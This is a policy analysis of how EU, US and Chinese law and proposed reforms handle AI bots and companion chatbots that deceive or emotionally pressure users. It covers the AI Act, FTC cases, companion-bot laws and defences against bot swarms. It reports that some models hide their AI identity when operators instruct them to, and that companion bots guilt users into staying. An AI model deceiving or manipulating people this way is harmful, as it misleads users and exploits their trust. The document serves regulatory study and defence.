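The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique works outside awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. A deceptive one presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. A manipulative one influences people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if they notice the influence but cannot resist it. Here EU law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues, who would classify open, irresistible pressure as coercion. No human has to intend the manipulation. A companion bot that learned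 in training to use guilt could meet this condition, unless the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken proper precautions.

The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially or has that effect. Regulators normally consider an average member of the group the system reaches, a test they borrow from consumer law. If the manipulation is tailored to one person, they can consider that person instead.

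The distortion must also make people appreciably less able to make an informed choice, and so lead them to make one they would not have made otherwise. The guidelines include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause someone significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. Long-lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies, but brief, reversible effects may not qualify unless they happen often. Regulators may treat a lesser harm as significant if the victims are children, elderly or disabled.

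A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

### Why a changed mood may not be enough

The guidelines mention mood changes only as a step towards something else. In their example, an AI system uses background sounds or images to make users anxious, and the anxiety influences their behaviour to the point of significant harm.

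Suppose an undisclosed bot makes a man gloomy for a month, but he does everything he would have done anyway. The bot has deceived him and made his life worse without distorting any decision. If the gloom deepens into depression, that is a psychological harm, but the article requires the harm to come from his distorted behaviour rather than directly from the messages.

His lawyer could reply that he would have stopped answering if he had known he was talking to a bot. The argument is reasonable because the European Commission accepts that impersonation can damage people's ability to make informed decisions about who they are dealing with, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

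The bot that angers a political group more clearly affects behaviour, because its targets post, argue and perhaps march. Significant harm is harder to show. In the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, the anger people reported after seeing hostile posts did not measurably last, so a regulator would probably consider it brief and reversible. That would change if the bot incited members to violence, which the guidelines treat as significant harm.

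A regulator also cannot add up millions of tiny effects. The number of people affected helps to show that a harm is significant, but the effect on each individual must also be material. The tiny drop in everyone's mood in the earlier invented example would fail this test because no one's mood changed noticeably.

Companion apps come closest to breaching the ban. One of the guidelines' examples is an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. A user who stays on an app for half an hour at bedtime out of guilt is far from that level of harm, but a teenager who gives up friends for the same companion over a year may be close to it.

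The ban probably doesn't cover the bot that secretly cheers up lonely users, as long as nobody is significantly harmed. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't list loneliness, and it also requires significant harm.

### What EU consumer law adds

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers some cases that the AI Act's ban misses. It forbids traders to use misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision they otherwise wouldn't. Nobody has to prove significant harm, or even that the practice changed a particular customer's decision. For example, a dating app that invents an admirer to sell a subscription would clearly break this rule.

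The directive might also apply to the labelled companion. In guidance from 2021, the Commission counted continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a commercial decision. A company that makes users feel guilty so that they stay could therefore be using an unfair practice, even if they pay nothing extra. But the directive binds only traders, so it doesn't cover a political group or a well-meaning stranger.

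### The duty to say that it is an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, did not postpone it. The amendment delayed a separate duty in Article 50(2), to put machine-readable marks in AI-made content, until 2 December for systems already on the market before August.

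The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions and AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually satisfy the duty to disclose that a system is AI. Hiding a notice in the terms and conditions does not satisfy it, and neither does calling the bot an "assistant". Companions and other systems whose users may become distressed or attached will probably also need periodic reminders. Every system covered must disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

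An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for somebody, should also disclose whom it is acting for. But Article 50(1) does not require any bot to disclose that it is trying to change a user's feelings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on opinions suggests that such a disclosure can work where a label that only identifies the bot as AI does not. For a companion bot that nobody mistakes for a human, EU law therefore requires the kind of notice that is least likely to help.

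The duty under Article 50(1) falls on the provider. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. This includes an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use. Someone who only uses a finished system is a "deployer" and does not have this duty.

If an operator rents a finished chatbot and tells it to pose as a friendly widow, the chatbot's provider must still have designed it to disclose that it is an AI. The article covers finished systems, not the underlying language models, so an operator who builds a bot on someone else's model becomes its provider and takes on this duty. The duty matters because leading models will hide that they are AI if the operator tells them to, as Wynne found.

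### What the disclosure duty leaves out

The duty does not apply where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The European Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt, such as a coding tool that only professional developers can use. Knowing that chatbots exist is not enough to make it obvious that a particular account is one.

A second exception lets the authorities use undisclosed AI to detect or investigate crime if the law authorises it. For example, they may use an AI to pose as a criminal's customer. The exception does not cover police chatbots that take crime reports from the public, which must disclose that they are AI.

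The AI Act also excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation need not disclose the AI. An EU university that repeated the Zurich experiment could probably rely on the same exclusion. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply, so the university would need a legal basis for profiling strangers.

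Article 50(1) does not apply if people properly review an AI's drafts and send them as their own side of a conversation, as Koko's volunteers probably did. The possibility of a human stepping in does not remove the duty, so an office whose clerks click "approve" without reading would have a weak defence.

Simple scripts fall outside the Act because they are not AI systems. A bot that posts prepared insults on a timer, or likes posts its operator chooses, may therefore need no label under Article 50.

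A bot that publishes AI-written posts but never converses falls under Article 50(4), which requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission counts communicating opinions as informing. In the swimming-pool example, AI-written posts about the mayor and the petition would need labels. The operator could avoid them only if somebody with relevant knowledge had checked the facts and a named person or organisation took editorial responsibility, which would defeat the purpose of posing as parents. Very short posts that convey no facts or opinions are exempt, and so are people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way.

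The AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The term covers only systems that infer feelings from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so this rule doesn't apply to a companion chatbot that infers from typed messages that its user is lonely.

Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of turnover. National authorities enforce most of the Act. Since the July amendment, the EU's AI Office has had sole charge of AI systems built into very large platforms, and of most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of its systems and order it to preserve data.

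### What large platforms must do in the EU

A platform that only hosts someone else's bot is neither its provider nor its deployer, so the AI Act does not require the platform to label it. The platform's duties come from the Digital Services Act of 2022. The strictest apply to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, which must assess and reduce "systemic risks". *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* says these include risks to elections, civic discourse, public health and mental wellbeing.

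Platforms must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how people could manipulate the service, including by "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" (quoted in Prighter's *Article 34*). They must then reduce the risks they find through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* notes that they must also consider how those measures affect fundamental rights, because removing too much content is also a risk.

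This is the only EU duty here that could cover all 300 bots in the pool example, including those that only like and repost. It also covers risks to mental wellbeing, even if nobody makes a bad decision. But it only requires platforms to manage the risk, so they don't have to remove every bot, and a user upset by a bot can't demand a particular result.

The European Commission used these powers to open proceedings against TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the result of a presidential vote. EFF reports that the investigation covered the platform's recommendations and the risk that coordinated fake accounts or automation had exploited them. The case was about the integrity of the election rather than how voters felt.

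### California's bot law

The United States has no general federal law that makes bots identify themselves. The best-known state law is California's SB 1001, passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the operator does this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a commercial sale or purchase or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

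The law is hard to use because it requires deception about both who is speaking and what is said. Suppose a bot poses as a local mother before an election and truthfully reports that a candidate voted to close the pool. The operator has lied about who is speaking, but it is doubtful that they have deceived anyone about the content. If there is no election, the bot can also lie about the politician without breaking this law. Nor does the law cover a bot that befriends lonely people and sells nothing.

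SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. California's attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, so emotional harm alone is not enough. SB 1001 also imposes no duty on the platforms where bots operate.

Maine's 2025 law is simpler. It bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it is not. It does not require proof of intent, but it still covers only trade.

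### Fake messages from real people

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has done the most against the third test case, an app whose fake messages upset or tease users into paying. It relies on a federal ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices. To prove deception, it must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to upset anyone.

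One of its early cases closely resembles the dating app with an invented admirer. In 2014 the FTC took action against JDI Dating, a company based in England that used fake profiles to message new users. The messages seemed to come from interested people nearby, and users had to buy a membership to answer them. JDI agreed to pay $616,165.

NGL Labs ran an app that let people, many of them teenagers, invite anonymous messages from friends. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the company itself had sent computer-generated messages such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did". Users who wondered which friend had sent these messages could pay up to $9.99 a week to find out, but received only vague hints. The regulators also accused NGL of marketing the app to children and of exaggerating how well its AI filtered out bullying. NGL settled for $5 million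 and agreed not to offer the app to anyone under 18.

The FTC brought a similar case against Sendit in September 2025. It alleged that Sendit's owner, Iconic Hearts, sent users fake messages such as "have you ever done drugs?" and charged them to reveal a sender who did not exist. More than 116,000 users reported in 2022 that they were under 13, and the FTC accused the company of collecting children's data without their parents' consent. The FTC announced the NGL case with a settlement, but it filed this one as a contested lawsuit, so its claims were still allegations.

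All three complaints concerned false messages and payments. The FTC did not have to measure users' moods, and it would have struggled to base a case on them. To treat a practice as unfair, it must show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its policy since 1980 has been that emotional impact alone is not ordinarily enough. A free app that sent the same messages just to watch teenagers worry would be harder to punish.

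### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, its operator must say clearly that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the bot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

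An early version of the bill would also have required reasonable steps to keep bots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging heavier use. The legislature dropped that provision, and the law as passed does not forbid a companion bot from making an adult feel guilty about saying goodbye.

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who may harm themselves. Operators must also tell every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation. Most of the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied would come before the first three-hour reminder.

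### China's rules on human-like AI

China has tried to regulate emotional pressure directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI products that imitate people and interact with them emotionally. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as moving beyond content control to address wider social risks, especially addiction and psychological harm.

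The draft forbade providers from damaging users' mental health through emotional manipulation, or leading them into unreasonable decisions through "emotional traps". Emotional companionship services would have to provide an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go. That describes the fourth test case almost exactly, although a draft is not binding.

Five government bodies adopted the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence as one of the growing risks that prompted them.

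China's final rules cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in "continuous emotional interactions", according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment had noted that the draft might cover either companion bots alone or nearly every chatbot. The word "continuous" suggests that the final rules exclude ordinary help desks. For minors, the services may not generate content that could trigger extreme emotional responses, encourage unsafe behaviour or promote harmful habits. The ban on triggering extreme emotional responses applies regardless of what the child then buys or decides.

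According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These duties suit companies that launch products, but someone who hides a few bots among ordinary social media accounts is unlikely to comply with them.

Older Chinese rules cover some of those bots. The Deep Synthesis Regulation, in effect since January 2023, requires a prominent label on AI dialogue that imitates a person if it could confuse the public. China's consumer protection law also lets customers claim three times the price from a seller who defrauds them, which would help someone who had paid to read a letter from an invented admirer.

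### The four test cases under three systems

The table uses the American state laws as they were passed. For China, it notes where a rule comes from the draft.

| Test case | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed bot angers a political group | Must disclose if an AI converses with people; AI-written posts on public matters usually need labels; banned only if distorted decisions cause significant harm | Illegal in California if it knowingly deceives people to influence an election; otherwise mostly lawful | Probably outside the rules on human-like services; AI dialogue that could confuse the public needs a label |
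| Undisclosed bot cheers up lonely users | Must disclose; probably not banned | No general duty to disclose; state companion laws may apply if it keeps up a relationship | May count as a human-like service; needs a label if it could confuse the public |
| App's fake messages upset or tease users into paying | Illegal under consumer law; also banned by the AI Act if an AI causes significant harm | Illegal under federal consumer law | Illegal under consumer law |
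| Labelled companion uses guilt to keep a user talking | Possibly an unfair commercial practice; banned if it causes significant harm, such as severe dependence | California and New York require notices and self-harm procedures but do not ban the guilt trip | Covered as a human-like service; the draft banned emotional manipulation and obstructing users who want to leave |

### Bots that sell nothing

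The law is strongest where a company takes money. An operator who takes no money and wants to keep a political group furious for years, when no election is approaching, breaks neither SB 1001 nor consumer law. In the EU, that operator would have to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but could lawfully keep posting infuriating material if it was labelled. A wider American law would face the free-speech objections described earlier.

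Individuals who try to change someone's mood in private are even less regulated. A man who uses a chatbot to write cruel anonymous messages to a former colleague may break laws against harassment or threats if the messages are severe enough, but steady, polite discouragement may break no law. The AI Act exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so only the chatbot's provider would have a duty under the Act to him or the colleague.

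### Operators in other countries

EU law formally reaches beyond Europe. Article 50 applies to a foreign provider who puts a system on the European market or whose system's output people use there, unless that use was unforeseeable or unauthorised. The FTC's case against JDI shows that regulators can also act across borders when a company has a name, customers and a bank account. Enforcement is harder against an anonymous operator with rented phone numbers, who has none of these. A government that runs bots against another country is also unlikely to hand over its own staff.

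China's draft rules on AI companions did not cover products aimed at users overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. A Chinese company could therefore have offered users abroad an AI companion that it could not lawfully offer at home.

If nobody can find a bot's operator, only the platform is left to pursue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to at least look for automated manipulation. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, including through bots.

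### Proving intent and harm

California's law depends on the operator's intent, and operators who hide behind false accounts rarely leave written evidence of it. The EU's ban avoids this problem by accepting either a manipulative aim or a manipulative effect, but it also requires a plausible link from the technique to a distorted decision, and from that decision to significant harm.

Current research has mostly measured the tone of posts, so it would rarely provide that link for a social media bot. Evidence about votes is also limited. In a doctoral thesis on political bots and the AI Act, Yardimci (2025) notes that researchers have studied bots' effects on elections but have not established them for certain.

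Companies are easier to investigate because they keep records. If a company tested ten replies to "goodnight" in its companion app and kept the one that delayed users longest, the results would show both what the company wanted and how well the reply worked. The AI Office could order a company under its supervision to preserve such results. They would not show whether users suffered unless the company had also asked users how they felt.

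## The policy options compared

Existing law does little about anonymous bot operators who sell nothing, or about labelled companion bots that make users feel guilty for leaving. Most proposed rules would help with one of these problems but barely affect the other, because rules about who is speaking do not limit emotional pressure.

### A ban on machines that pose as people

The computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a disclosure rule in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), named after a Victorian law that required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of each motor vehicle in Britain. Designers would have to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and each system would have to identify itself at the start of an interaction.

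In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI that passes for human to forged money and argued for criminal penalties for both those who make it and those who pass it on. A forged banknote cheats whoever accepts it, and once forgeries are common, people start to doubt real notes too. Dennett feared the same loss of trust between people online. He also proposed a technical measure modelled on the pattern in many banknotes that photocopiers detect to block copying. AI companies would put a comparable mark in their systems' output, and phones and computers would detect it and warn the user.

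A ban would cover bots that anger a political group, bots that secretly cheer up lonely users, and admirers invented by a dating app. It would not cover labelled companion bots or bots that only like and repost. Much of its effect would come from putting duties on the companies that build models as well as on bot operators, because regulators can find those companies but often can't find the operators.

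A ban would catch harmless disguises, such as the satirist's argumentative bot, though lawmakers could exempt those. A harder problem is that anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, and rewording a text can weaken a hidden mark. The best reply draws on Dennett's comparison with forgery, which laws have not ended but have made rare enough that shopkeepers still take cash. This argument is persuasive for casual operators, who will use whichever commercial service is easiest, but much less so for a government that runs its own models.

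### A general duty to label bots

A labelling duty is milder, because a bot could keep a human name and face as long as the label appeared. The EU already has one for AI that converses with people. In the United States, the GUARD Act, as introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. Because the bill covers chatbots, it would not apply to a bot that only likes posts.

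A general duty to label bots would cover the same three test cases as a ban, but it relies on operators to comply, and an operator who wants to enrage a political group has the most to lose by doing so. If some bots are labeled, people might even be more easily deceived by those that aren't. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. The experiment measured beliefs about news, not feelings, but readers could similarly assume that a post without a bot label was written by a person.

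Supporters can answer that a labelling duty makes violations easier to prove. A regulator who obtains an operator's records would need to show only that software wrote the messages and that they carried no label. The regulator would not have to prove what the operator intended or whether anyone suffered, and cases under current law tend to fail on those two points.

A label could also state the bot's purpose. For the companion bot, only this kind of label would tell users anything new, but it would also be the hardest to defend in an American court.

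### Proof of personhood

A platform could ask people to show that they are human instead of asking bots to identify themselves. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described one way to do this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A person first satisfies an issuer, perhaps a government office, that they are human and do not already hold one of its credentials. The issuer then gives them a digital credential, which they keep on their phone. When they join a website, the phone proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.

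The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the site bans that pseudonym, the person can't return under a new one. Nobody can link the person's pseudonyms across sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. Adler and colleagues reasoned that AI could not visit an office in person or break the best cryptography.

If a site allowed three accounts per credential, an operator with 300 bots would need 100 people to lend their credentials. At an assumed fee of €20 each, that would cost €2,000, compared with about €4 for 300 fake accounts on X at the prices the Riga researchers found. Any realistic fee would make large networks much more expensive. Like X's liveness check, the scheme would do little about a single bot that befriends lonely people, because its operator could use their own credential. It would not affect the dating app or the companion app, which send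 messages from their own systems.

World, a scheme co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has used a device called the Orb to photograph people's irises and check that nobody registers twice. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024, after complaints that included allegations about the scanning of minors. BrightID has avoided biometrics by having users vouch for people they know.

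In a January 2026 article in *Science* on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity among the most promising defences but warn that it is "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks put privacy at risk, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They therefore propose letting verified people post anonymously and repeating the check from time to time. They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee to deter operators of many accounts, though a fee would exclude some people too.

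An issuer could also refuse credentials to a government's critics. Having several independent issuers reduces that danger but lets one person collect several credentials. People without credentials would lose less if platforms let them keep posting and just gave their likes less weight in the rankings.

### Limits on emotional pressure

A ban on targeting emotions could cover companion bots that are labelled as bots, which rules about identity cannot. Taken literally, it would also outlaw charity appeals and most election speeches. European proposals therefore concentrate on businesses. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement. Their brief for the DSA Observatory (2026) proposed that companies breach their professional duties if they exploit consumers' "digital vulnerability".

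On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its own plan, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the Act, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

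The Act would also ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. According to Eastmoney's summary of a leaked draft, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), these include faked notices that somebody has contacted the user, which describes the dating app's invented admirer almost exactly. Such messages can already break consumer law, but regulators would no longer have to prove case by case that they are unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the ban because the need for complex legal assessments has let familiar tricks spread.

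The companion bot would face lighter rules. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay and certain AI interactions, and mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. In the leaked draft, these interactions were ones that simulate a relationship to keep people engaged. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal also writes into law the Commission's existing view that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, which would strengthen a case against a companion bot that pleads with users to stay.

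Whether the switch would help depends on how many people find it. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, finds that hard to accept, and notes that 58% of consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. She expects the settings to be confusing, like those on cookie banners, and worries that companies will cite the switch as a defence against charges of manipulation.

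The Commission wants to go further for children. Its proposed KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, a system also could not reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations, except for safety reasons.

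Such rules may stop a bot from doing what makes it useful. A companion bot can hardly comfort a lonely teenager without warmth, and Roeingh asks how a provider can predict when attachment will become dependency, particularly when no single message looks harmful. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Remembering a child's fears may deepen the child's attachment to the bot, but without that memory the bot may miss a warning of suicide.

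Because dependency is hard to define, the best option is to regulate conduct that outsiders can test. A rule could ban companion bots from pleading, teasing or pretending to hold users back when they say goodbye. To check compliance, a regulator could have software say goodbye many times and count the manipulative replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The rule would still allow bots to be warm during the rest of the conversation. It would not require measuring users' moods, but it would miss slower kinds of pressure.

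The Commission's impact assessment, as reported by Eastmoney, estimates that complying with the whole Digital Fairness Act would also cost businesses €678 million a year, against yearly benefits of €13.7 billion once consumers' lost time is included. Those figures cover money and time across all online commerce and don't measure how much better companion users would feel. The German government had already objected in October that nobody had adequately shown the need to turn the directive into a regulation.

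### Defending against swarms

Consumer law doesn't bind a political operator who sells nothing. Schroeder and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes computer scientists, psychologists and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, address that kind of operator. By a malicious AI swarm they mean a set of AI-controlled accounts with five features:

- They keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content.
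- They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Older networks of false accounts had limited reach. When Russia's Internet Research Agency used people to run false Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the accounts' content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of bots could do more because it can test many messages, keep the most successful and stay in a community for months. The bots could then make a view look popular in groups that normally disagree.

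The article is a policy argument, not an experiment, and it presents these harms as conditional. It is mainly about opinions and social norms, and it includes no measurements of readers, including their moods.

They don't expect any defence to be foolproof, so they aim to make swarms expensive to run and likely to be caught. Their first measure is constant detection, with public audits of how it works. Platforms would scan live traffic for coordination that independent people would be unlikely to produce. Software would judge how accounts behave, so nobody would have to rule on whether a post was true. Developers could test the detectors against simulated swarms on an artificial network before real swarms appeared.

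Users could also switch on an "AI shield", which would mark posts that probably came from a swarm, explain why, and let users hide them or move them down the feed. If the shield scored posts on the user's device, the platform would not learn what the user had chosen to avoid. Users could pool anonymous reports as an early warning, although a swarm could file false reports against its opponents.

Origin checks would make it harder to invent identities by using the anonymous verification described earlier and cryptographic proof of where a message came from. An "AI Influence Observatory" would connect universities, charities and international bodies, which would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could use the reports to justify penalties.

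The authors suggest putting financial pressure on platforms that refuse to comply, for example by removing them from advertising markets or app stores. They doubt voluntary promises will be enough, partly because users can't tell which platforms have the most bots and so can't punish them by leaving.

Of the four test cases, these measures reach only the bot that angers a political group, and only if it belongs to a network. They also carry a serious risk of mistakes. If 300 real parents in the swimming-pool example agreed at a meeting to post that evening, and many of them copied a suggested text, their posts could be mistaken for a swarm's because they really would be coordinated. The paper acknowledges that genuine campaigns often come in such bursts and that swarms will learn to imitate them. It calls for platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for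 correcting errors. Shields offer a further safeguard, since a wrongly marked parent loses some readers but keeps the account.

Political abuse is harder to guard against. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could enforce badly designed rules selectively against platforms they dislike. Politicians are often among the main sources of manipulative messages, so they may also exempt their own campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues propose public audits, rules that cover parties and officeholders, and an observatory that no single government controls. These would help in a country with independent courts. Without such courts, a government could use the power to remove a platform from app stores to silence all its users, and an audit published afterwards would do little to help them.

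### Why friendly swarms cannot cancel hostile ones

Someone who judges bots by their results might prefer to answer an angry swarm with a calming one. Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why the calming swarm would be at a disadvantage. Platforms tend to spread outrage, fear and group loyalty further than civil or careful messages, so the hostile side gets more attention for the same effort. Well-meaning operators also refuse to use deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation, the methods that make hostile swarms effective.

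The second reason would not stop an operator who thinks good results excuse deception. The first would still apply, though, and the operator would add more fake people to the discussion. The paper warns that even openly labelled counter-messages could drown out human voices if there were too many.

They would allow labelled defensive bots only under independent oversight, and only to respond to a verified attack or prepare a community for one. They consider this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use such bots to suppress dissent. They are less worried about people who lack time or fluency and openly use AI to take part in politics.

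### Changing what feeds reward

A platform can also make angering people less rewarding. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue, pay nothing for content that malicious swarms have spread, and publish audited figures for bot traffic.

Partial detection would be enough to make a difference. In the swimming-pool example, bots raised the bitter post's score from 0.08 to 0.15, past the calm post's 0.11. If the platform discounts a share x of the bots' effect, the bitter post scores

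0.08 + 0.07 × (1 − x)

which stays below 0.11 as long as x is more than about 57%. The platform could miss two bots in five and still keep the calm post ahead. If it wrongly discounts a real person's like, that person loses a small amount of influence over the feed and may never notice, which is a much milder error than a suspension.

A broader reform would stop platforms from ranking posts mainly by predicted clicks and replies. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by what users said they wanted to see reduced angry and partisan posts. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that seeing fewer such posts would reduce anger, at least while people scroll. The reform needs no bot detection, since it reduces the reach of infuriating posts whoever wrote them. It would affect the bot that angers a political group, but not private conversations or messages inside an app.

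Such a reform would also demote justified anger. Residents with good reason to be furious about their pool would reach fewer neighbours, and Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences might strengthen echo chambers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court also treated the way platforms curate their feeds as expression, so a law that dictated the ranking would be open to legal challenge in the US. Lawmakers could answer both objections by requiring platforms to offer a choice of rankings, so that anyone who wanted angry posts could still see them. But few people change default settings, so a choice would probably achieve less than a new default.

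### Data for independent researchers

Outsiders can't judge most of these measures without data that platforms hold, such as which accounts they removed and who had seen those accounts' posts. The EU already gives approved researchers a route to some data from the largest platforms. In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators reintroduced in 2023, would have made platforms share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation approved. Schroeder and colleagues want incentives for access that protects privacy, and secure environments where approved researchers can work.

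Giving researchers access to platform data would not stop any of the four bots. It could help researchers count the people wrongly flagged as bots and see whether removing a network changed the tone of a discussion. They would still have to ask volunteers about their moods, but they could combine the answers with records of what each volunteer had seen.

The main drawback of giving researchers access to platform data is the risk to users' privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, data that an academic had gathered through a Facebook quiz app reached a political consultancy. Secure environments address this risk well, because researchers can run their analysis on the platform's systems and take away only totals. They are less reassuring for companion apps, where the records are people's most private conversations, which nobody should read without the user's agreement.

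### Where the three views agree

The table shows how people who object to manipulation, people who judge by results, and defenders of free speech would probably respond to each option.

| Option | Test cases it reaches | Depends mainly on | Objectors to manipulation | Those who judge by results | Defenders of free speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on posing as human | Angering bot, cheering bot, fake messages | Detection, and honesty where operators run their own models | Accept | Accept, with exceptions for bots that do enough good | Accept only against fraud or similar harm |
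| General duty to label | Angering bot, cheering bot, fake messages | Operators' honesty | Accept, but want the purpose stated too | Accept if most of the comfort survives | Accept for sales bots and large election networks |
| Proof of personhood | Angering bot, if it is part of a network | Neither; relies on issuers | Accept as a partial remedy | Accept if it excludes few people | Accept if voluntary and anonymous |
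| Ban on faked contact notices | Fake messages | Neither; regulators can test the app | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Limits on emotional pressure | Labelled companion | Neither; regulators can test the app | Accept | Accept if users end up better off | Mostly reject, except for narrow commercial rules |
| Swarm detection and shields | Angering bot, if it is part of a network | Detection | Accept | Accept if errors are rare | Accept shields, reject government mandates |
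| Discounting and not paying for fake activity | Angering bot, if it is part of a network | Detection | Accept | Accept | Accept if platforms choose it |
| New ranking rules | Angering bot | Neither | Accept, though the deception remains | Accept if trials show a benefit | Reject as a legal duty |
| Data for researchers | None directly | Neither | Accept | Accept | Accept with strong privacy rules |

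All three can support a ban on faked contact notices, because these deceive people, leave them worse off and amount to fraud. They can also agree that platforms should stop counting and paying for fake activity, since an operator has no obvious right to have 280 false likes treated as real interest from the public, and the operator's own post stays up. All three support research access because each hopes the evidence will strengthen its own case.

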